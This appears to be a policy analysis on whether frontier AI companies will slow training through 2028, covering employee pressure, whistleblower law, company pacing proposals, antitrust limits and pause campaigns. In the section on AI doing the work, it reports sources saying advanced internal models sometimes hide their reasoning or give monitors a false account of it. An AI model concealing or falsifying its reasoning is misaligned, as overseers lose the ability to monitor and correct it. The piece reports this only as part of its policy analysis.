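On 24 November 2026, many insiders went to the press without resigning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

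This is the closest thing to a staff demand for a training halt. But the sources were anonymous and did not make a joint demand, and outsiders don't know how many of them want training to stop or whether they do work that a training run depends on. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, citing the pretraining delay.

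The same day, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. In premarket trading that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time. The story may not have caused the fall, but employees who own shares can see that a damaging leak might cost them money.

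### When staff won before, and whether it lasted

Technology workers won their best-known victory at Google in 2018. Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

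The staff won partly because the contract was worth very little to Google compared with its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. But other contractors took over the work, so the project continued, and in February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build weapons, after less than seven years. A promise made in 2026 that lasted as long would still hold at the end of 2028. The bigger obstacle to a slowdown is that other companies can do the work instead. If staff stop one company's training run and a rival trains a similar model, frontier AI development hardly slows.

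Google's employees tried again in 2026, when hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the signers wanted their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same demands. Even so, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signers only had to ask their companies to follow a competitor that had already refused, an advantage that staff asking for a slower training schedule lack.

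In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse a major decision. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board brought him back and resigned. Altman returned within a week, most of the directors left, and he still runs the company three years later.

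Several things made that threat unusually strong. Nearly everyone joined it, and Microsoft's offer meant that nobody who left would have lost an income or stopped working on frontier AI. The staff and OpenAI's investors also wanted the same outcome, and many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. A walkout to slow AI would have none of these advantages. Investors would oppose it, and strikers who joined a rival would only move the work to another company. Employers that don't build frontier models, such as safety nonprofits and government institutes, have far fewer jobs and pay much less. The revolt also weakened the kind of board that might later have ordered a slowdown.

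The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 was a much smaller effort. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff criticise them, to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes failed. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped the clauses that stopped former staff from disparaging it, after the press reported that departing staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had earned. The next year, California passed a law that gave the letter's signers part of what they wanted. The law may outlast Google's pledge because it is harder to withdraw than a company principle, but it protects employees who give warnings and does not restrict training.

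### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep their directors informed of the reports.

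These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they probably wouldn't cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon. They also don't cover talking to journalists, which the sources for the November story did. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but training a more powerful model too quickly is not illegal.

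Even a protected report would not stop a training run. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so the maximum fine for one violation is about twelve minutes of its revenue. A report would mainly give officials and legislators reliable information, which could matter a great deal if Congress were already considering a binding limit.

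A federal bill would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it does not appear to have passed either chamber. It would cover employees and contractors across the AI industry who report security weaknesses, legal violations or serious dangers to regulators or Congress. The bill would make it safer to tell Congress that a company had faked a pause, but like SB 53, it would not give anyone the power to order one.

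### Money, replacement and votes

Staff can bargain because they are scarce and valuable. Anthropic's revenue over the past year came to $6.6 million per employee. A company that loses a senior researcher loses more than an average employee's output, since that person may know things about training that nobody has written down and may take that knowledge to a rival.

On the other hand, the companies hire very quickly. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, a net gain of about 200 people a month, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At that pace, ten resignations equal about a day and a half of growth, although most new hires can't do a senior researcher's job.

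Growth also reduces the share of employees who are worried, and resignations reduce it further. Suppose 100 people in a company of 1,000 would refuse to work on a training run they thought unsafe. If 50 of them quit in protest and the company grows to 2,000 by hiring people without the same concern, the share who would refuse falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. Coxon's public warning may have had more effect than he would have had by staying at Anthropic. But if fifty colleagues followed him one at a time, the later resignations would attract much less attention, and each would still leave the company with one fewer objector.

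Share wealth can make employees either more or less likely to press for a slowdown. At the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise price, an average of about $18.5 million per employee, though the holdings must be very unequal and some belong to former staff. People who haven't yet earned their shares have a strong reason to stay and to avoid harming the company. This incentive will last for most of the period in question, because Anthropic had a further $23.7 billion of stock awards to account for over an average of about 2.1 years, or until August 2028.

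But people who already own shares can afford to leave. Eligible Anthropic staff could sell up to 10 percent of their covered shares from the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. So in 2027 Anthropic will probably have many employees who no longer need their salary. Some may use that freedom to object. Others may retire, which would again remove them from any argument over the schedule.

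Anthropic's employees also have a weak formal vote. The company created a special class of shares for them that carries votes on a few matters, according to the prospectus it filed in October. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders need the employees' votes to do so, employees could protect a cautious trust by withholding them, but they could not order a delay themselves.

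### When AI does the work

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The upward trend is hardly in doubt, because Claude models also wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

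At first, automation might make each employee more powerful. By the third quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic were each adding about 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint. If only one engineer understood what a group of AI agents was doing, that engineer could hold up about 45 times as much code as before by refusing to work. But the refusal would hold up almost nothing if a colleague could take over the agents in an afternoon. AI models are getting better at explaining a project to a newcomer, which makes such a handover easier.

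A simple calculation shows who loses influence first. Let $h$ be the share of a project's time that depends on human work, and let $s$ be the share of staff who refuse to do it. If the remaining staff divide the work equally among themselves, the project takes longer by

$$D = h\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If half of a project's time depends on human work and a tenth of the staff refuse to do it, the project takes about 5.6 percent longer. If automation cuts the human share to a tenth, the same refusal adds only about 1.1 percent. If 90 percent of staff refuse, a project that is half human takes five and a half times as long, and one that is a tenth human still takes nearly twice as long. The formula assumes employees are interchangeable, so it underestimates the delay when a few people with rare skills refuse.

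This implies that a group the size of Anthropic's signers loses most of its bargaining power well before AI can run research by itself. An action on the scale of OpenAI's 2023 revolt would work for longer, but it is far harder to organise, and no staff action in 2026 came close to that size. So staff influence over training schedules probably shrinks as the risk grows, because dangerous self-improvement requires AI to do most of the research, and by then executives need fewer people's cooperation. Staff who want to use this influence have a better chance of succeeding in 2027 than in late 2028.

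At the same time, employees may become more important as witnesses. Mills describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Customers and independent researchers could not test such models, so outsiders would depend heavily on what employees told them. But employees could also come to know less. Her sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it, which limits what employees can report. Anthropic's restricted clusters will also reduce the number of people who would notice if the company broke a promise.

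### How to tell whether staff caused a delay

Good evidence that employees caused a delay would show that executives had planned to go ahead, that employees objected before the plan changed, and that executives changed it because of the objection. An internal schedule, a dated refusal by employees and a later decision that refers to the refusal would be convincing. A delay that ended when the company met conditions set by its staff would also be strong evidence. A delay that follows a petition by a few weeks is weak evidence, especially when something alarming happened in the same weeks.

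The record of 2026 doesn't meet this standard. In September Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response to this", but "this" could refer to the July statement or to the rising concern around it. The dates suggest that the statement didn't cause OpenAI's first halt. OpenAI began the halt immediately after discovering the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced the attack a week before the statement appeared. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the attack had started a broader change in how the companies thought about scaling safely. The same source described real concern among researchers, so the attack may have had its effect partly by making executives take researchers' existing worries more seriously.

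The November press story cannot have caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the company had disclosed the delay in its prospectus four weeks earlier. Coxon's resignation and the July statement came before the delay. But the statement didn't ask for such a delay, and Amodei had signed it himself, so the simplest explanation is that he and many of his staff already agreed. Staff could still have affected the length of the delay or Anthropic's work during it, but only internal records would show whether they did.

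Comparing companies gives slightly stronger evidence of staff influence. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most signers and also paused the most training, while Google had fewer signers and announced no pause. However, companies whose leaders worry about AI also attract employees who worry about it, which would produce the same pattern without any pressure from staff. Delays at Google or Meta after their researchers organised would be better evidence, because leaders there have shown less interest in slowing down.

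The strongest candidate so far for a slowdown caused by employees is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which one news report attributed to safety concerns among the company's researchers. The decision affected a release, not a training run. Testing models is also part of those researchers' job, so OpenAI may have just followed its own procedure when the results were bad. The case would show that employees can make a company slow down if OpenAI's executives had wanted to release the model anyway and changed their minds because researchers threatened to quit or go public.

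## Could the leading AI companies agree on a common pace?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want limits that their rivals would also follow, and each published ideas for them in November 2026. By the start of December, no two companies had adopted the same limit on training. OpenAI and Anthropic could plausibly adopt a shared limit by the end of 2028 by copying each other's rules. A limit that also applied to Google, Meta and xAI would probably need a law.

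### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A company that slows down alone loses customers, revenue and recruits, and barely reduces the danger, because a rival soon builds a similar model. If all the leading companies slow down together, each roughly keeps its commercial position and gets more time for safety work, as Amodei argued in his September essay.

Whether a company would then keep to the deal depends on how much it could gain by cheating. Suppose it values a joint slowdown at 4, a race at 2, racing while its rival slows at 3, and slowing alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability $p$, slowing is worth $4p$ and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, so it should slow only if $p$ is above two-thirds. This is an assurance game, and good evidence that the rival will slow is enough to make slowing the better choice. But if racing while the rival slows is worth 5, the game becomes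 a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better at every value of $p$, and it would take a penalty for cheating to change that.

The companies describe their situation as an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, write that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They say September's training pause put them at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that a pause would need all the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed. These statements are probably sincere, but a company that intended to cheat would make them too. The temptation to cheat also grows as AI speeds up research, because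 a few months of secret racing would then produce a bigger lead.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has tried restraint on its own. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars.

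In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise to hold back models that were too dangerous for the safeguards it had. Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would later require something similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. But Anthropic could rewrite the promise at any time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus under its third level of safeguards without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

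A much larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The six-week pretraining delay that Anthropic chose nine months later, in November, is consistent with that policy. The company was probably in the lead that autumn, and six weeks is less than the few months that usually separate American developers. The old pledge would have applied whatever rivals did and lasted until the safeguards were ready, whereas the November delay was voluntary and has a target date that Anthropic can extend. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up part of a lead for safety. It is still unknown whether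 the company would let a rival overtake it, but the February policy suggests it wouldn't.

The question is becoming urgent. Shortly before its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently" meet its own policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional blog post by an OpenAI employee.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He said the steps needn't happen strictly in order. Evaluators come first because without them nobody could verify the later agreements.

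Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks this objection was fair in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models show those behaviours, and he thinks spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

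The November essay turns from agreements between companies to law, and gives five principles for legislation.

The first would require developers to assess a model's risks before they train it, use it internally or release it. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe. The third would require embedded evaluators. The fourth is the 60-to-90-day waiting period. The fifth would let a regulator block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

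The fifth principle would slow frontier AI the most, because it has no fixed end date. If safety research stalled, training would too. The principle is also the hardest to write into law, since somebody has to decide how much safety a given level of capability requires.

Risk assessments are easier to require, but a reluctant company can fill them with reassuring text. thezvi doubts that anyone could design a reporting requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic has one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

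### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a limit based on what a model has learned. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (people or programs reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works).

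Pachocki would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, then

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\ell}.$$

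Here $\ell$ is the log-perplexity, which falls as the model's predictions improve. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

On OpenAI's main test set, the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 percent. A later model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent, but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of pretraining discoveries as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

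A perplexity limit has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also covers gains from better algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the chips, it could then train a better model without exceeding a cap on chips, but a perplexity limit would still restrict it.

But perplexity doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining, as Pachocki says. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built the reasoning models of the next two and a half years. The limit would constrain developers more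 today, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Evaluators could reduce the first problem by measuring prediction per character. The second is harder to fix, since a model trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better without being more capable in general. Outsiders cannot check the published numbers because the code is private. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that near this floor a small fall in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability. A limit that looks distant on the graph might therefore be very close.

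On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This reason for a limit goes further than Amodei's main argument, that safety work needs time to catch up.

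Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. They want an agreement between developers and give governments no particular role, whereas Amodei wants a law.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who would enforce it | How others would see compliance |
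|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September and November) | Nothing directly | Each company at first, then the law | Evaluators' published reports |
| Coordination among democracies (Amodei, September) | The rate of unchecked AI progress | Companies, with government support | Embedded evaluators |
| Risk assessment and testing (Amodei, November) | Training, use or release of models judged unsafe | Government | Audited reports; tests by agencies or licensed outsiders |
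| Waiting period (Amodei, November) | Use of a new frontier model to build the next, for 60 to 90 days | Law | Probably records of use that evaluators could inspect |
| Capability tied to safeguards (Amodei, November) | Training or use of models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Law | Tests and audits |
| Common perplexity limits (Pachocki) | Development beyond an agreed score | Developers; no enforcer named | Published scores; no verifier named |
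| Evolving limits (Altman and Brockman) | How far AI exceeds people | Developers; no penalty named | Perplexity and other evaluations; no verifier named |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans could be compatible. Amodei's fifth principle requires a common measure of capability, and he has welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards one.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Suppose a company finishes training a new frontier model every 120 days, and the law sets a wait of 75 days, the middle of the proposed range. The newest model can then help build the next one for only 45 of the 120 days. The previous model, whose wait is already over, can help throughout.

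As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the cost depends mainly on how much better the new model is at research. If research goes at speed $s_0$ with the old model and $s_1$ with the new one, a wait of $W$ days sets the next model back by

$$D = W\left(1-\frac{s_0}{s_1}\right)$$

days. With the speeds used earlier, 1.7 for the old model and 1.9 for the new, the 75-day wait costs about 8 days, and the cycle lengthens from 120 days to 128. Progress is about 6 percent slower. Over two years that adds up to roughly six weeks, about as much as a single delay like Anthropic's at every leading company. If the new model doubled the speed of research from 4 to 8, the wait would cost 37.5 days and progress would be 24 percent slower.

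The delay cannot be longer than the wait itself. Even if the old model were useless by comparison, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 120 days to at most 195, slowing progress by at most 38 percent. Gaining a full year by the end of 2028 would require halving the rate of progress, and on these assumptions neither a 75-day nor a 90-day wait could do that by itself.

The rule would have much more effect if AI shortened the development cycle. If a company trained a new model every 60 days, a 75-day wait would end 15 days after it had finished training the successor, so no model could help build the next one. The rule therefore starts to constrain companies when self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants it to.

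Several other assumptions could change the result:

- The speeds have to describe research as a whole. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, a better model helps them less and the wait costs less.
- Researchers can rearrange their work. They could run long experiments during the wait and save the tasks that need the newest model for the remaining 45 days, which would make the true delay shorter than the formula gives.
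- Someone has to define a new frontier model. A company could divide one large improvement into several small updates that each fall below the threshold, or use an unfinished version of a model before its training officially ends.
- If a company could use a rival's newest public model during its own wait, the rule would lose much of its force.

Some people doubt that there is a runaway process to control. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. If he is right, the waiting period would prevent little but also have little downside, which makes it a reasonable precaution in case he is wrong.

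### What the companies have carried out

Companies have made the most progress on embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Faculty, have more limited access.

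These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

Employee-like access also has limits. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture matters for pacing, because a change in architecture can make a new model more capable. Six people also have a lot to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could probably confirm whether Anthropic kept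 a new model out of capability research for 14 days, but checking every training run at five companies would take far more people.

OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman hopes other developers will do the same. OpenAI currently judges its own safety cases, but they could become a joint limit if several companies refused to start a run without one and let outsiders reject weak arguments.

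The other American developers have mostly made statements rather than taken action. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI support pacing, but neither company appears to have matched Anthropic's waiting period or pretraining delay. Meta delayed Muse but did not back an industry-wide slowdown.

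Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly hostile to Amodei's plan. The article also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google may do careful safety work before each release, but its schedule gives Anthropic and OpenAI little reason to expect it to join them in slowing down.

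Google's choice matters a great deal because a joint pause, like one company's delay, slows the frontier only until the nearest developer outside it catches up. If OpenAI and Anthropic paused without Google, then once Google caught up, they would bear all the disadvantages of stopping without slowing the frontier any further. The same reasoning applies to Chinese developers if every American company joins, though they would take longer to catch up.

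### Is it legal for rivals to agree?

US competition law may forbid the agreement that would work best, a promise among the companies not to train models beyond a certain capability. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as a clear violation, and this promise closely resembles such a deal.

A safety motive might not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance with safety standards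 written through an open process, which courts generally treat more leniently.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Altman said the same month that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before they start building public confidence. These positions are compatible, because a company can publish its perplexity, write safety cases and give outside evaluators access without making an agreement with a rival. A shared cap on training carries much more legal risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers and competitors could still sue for three times their losses, so full protection would need an act of Congress.

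Companies can also reach a common pace without an agreement. Anthropic announced that it would admit evaluators whatever others did, and OpenAI then promised to match it. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait and OpenAI separately adopted one, they would in practice have set a joint industry limit, and each could say that it had decided alone. This is the most likely route to a joint limit by 2028. It suits modest rules best, because either company can drop a rule as freely as it adopted it.

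### Shareholders

Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, so it now has public investors who can see what restraint costs them. Its share price rose on the day of the essay, but this is very weak evidence of how they view delays, because Anthropic had already disclosed the postponed pretraining run in its prospectus.

The share sale itself is a better test. Investors paid the offer price, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives as $83 a share, after Anthropic had told them it was postponing its next model. They evidently didn't regard a delay of that length as ruinous. But they may have expected Anthropic to make up the time, and nobody has tested how they would react to a six-month delay or one that let Google take the lead.

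Anthropic's listing could make an agreement more or less likely. Public companies face pressure every quarter to report growth, and Anthropic has told investors that its plan depends on using AI to improve AI. But a joint limit would be easier to explain to shareholders than a delay by Anthropic alone, because the company would keep its position relative to competitors. This gives Anthropic's management a commercial reason to want rules for everyone, which is also why critics are suspicious of the proposal.

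### A cartel or a safety rule?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses the leading developers of wanting to write the rules and then shut out competitors. He argues that only companies that can afford large legal teams could cope with Amodei's proposals, and that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes both complaints.

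Economic theory gives the charge some support. Developers spend enormous sums replacing models that are only a few months old. If they all slowed down, each model would earn money for longer and each company could spend less on the next one, but customers would wait longer for better products. Companies in an ordinary cartel benefit from restricting output in the same way.

Defenders of pacing can reply that the limits would bind the largest developers first. A small company that adapts existing models would never trigger a waiting period for models that advance the frontier. The limits would also let rivals catch up, which leaders who form a cartel don't usually intend. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a competitor at 0.80 could keep improving until it reached the same level.

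That reply is convincing about followers but weaker about challengers. A new company usually wins customers from an established one by offering something clearly better, which a cap on capability would prevent. The leaders would keep their customers, chips and brands while nobody was allowed to overtake them. Fixed costs such as secure computing clusters and resident evaluators would also be a greater burden for a newcomer that had just reached the frontier.

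The details of a rule therefore matter more than the motives of whoever proposes it. Anthropic's record is mixed. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a federal law that sets minimum standards, lets states go further and leaves companies liable for the harm they cause. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers that autumn would have overridden some state AI laws. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it would also have let the government block a model only through a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A company trying to protect itself from regulators would prefer the draft to the essay, so the version Anthropic lobbies for in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than either document.

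## What do campaigners for a stop ask for, and does the public back them?

Campaigners for a stop want governments to forbid the training of more capable AI models, for anything from six months to several decades. Americans tell pollsters they want AI to develop more slowly, and majorities have supported a pause and even a ban. But in 2025 few Americans named AI among the country's biggest problems. There is no public evidence that campaigners have made a company stop training.

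### From six months to no end date

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, was an early signer, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and people could keep using systems already on the market.

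No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI the same year. Nobody released a clearly better model than GPT-4 during those six months, but developers were working on successors throughout, so release dates alone would wrongly suggest a pause. The letter's clearest effect was on public debate. Within days, pollsters began asking about a pause, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

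Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He is probably right about research on deception. But the letter also proposed using the time to work on shared safety rules and outside audits, which could have started without a deceptive model to study. A six-month pause would have held back about 4 points of progress on Epoch's index at the 2023 pace, compared with 7 at the recent pace.

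In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially everything). *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full statement, which says the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates; Steve Bannon, who ran Donald Trump's 2016 campaign; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

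The 2025 statement could attract such a mixed group partly because it left open the hard question of which training runs count as developing superintelligence. A company could agree with it and still start its next run on schedule. The 2023 letter was more specific, naming a model that nobody was to exceed.

### Three designs for a stop

Three groups have since worked out what a stop would involve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", which would work by changing the chips.

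| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months | Other AI research; existing products |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists and the public accept it | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until it is safe, potentially decades | Existing models; small or specialised training |
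| Plan A, 2026 | Rapid self-improvement, then any progress beyond the level of top human experts | Until about 2040, or longer | Slower training in monitored data centres |
| Hardwired pause, 2026 | Frontier training, and production of chips that can do it | About 10 years | Approved models on new chips |

**MIRI's agreement** is the strictest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer carries out, and require approval above $10^{22}$. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, over ten times the proposed maximum. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a stricter limit of $10^{23}$ for post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RL), because a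 limit on pretraining alone would leave those stages unrestricted. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let a run of the permitted size produce a stronger model every year.

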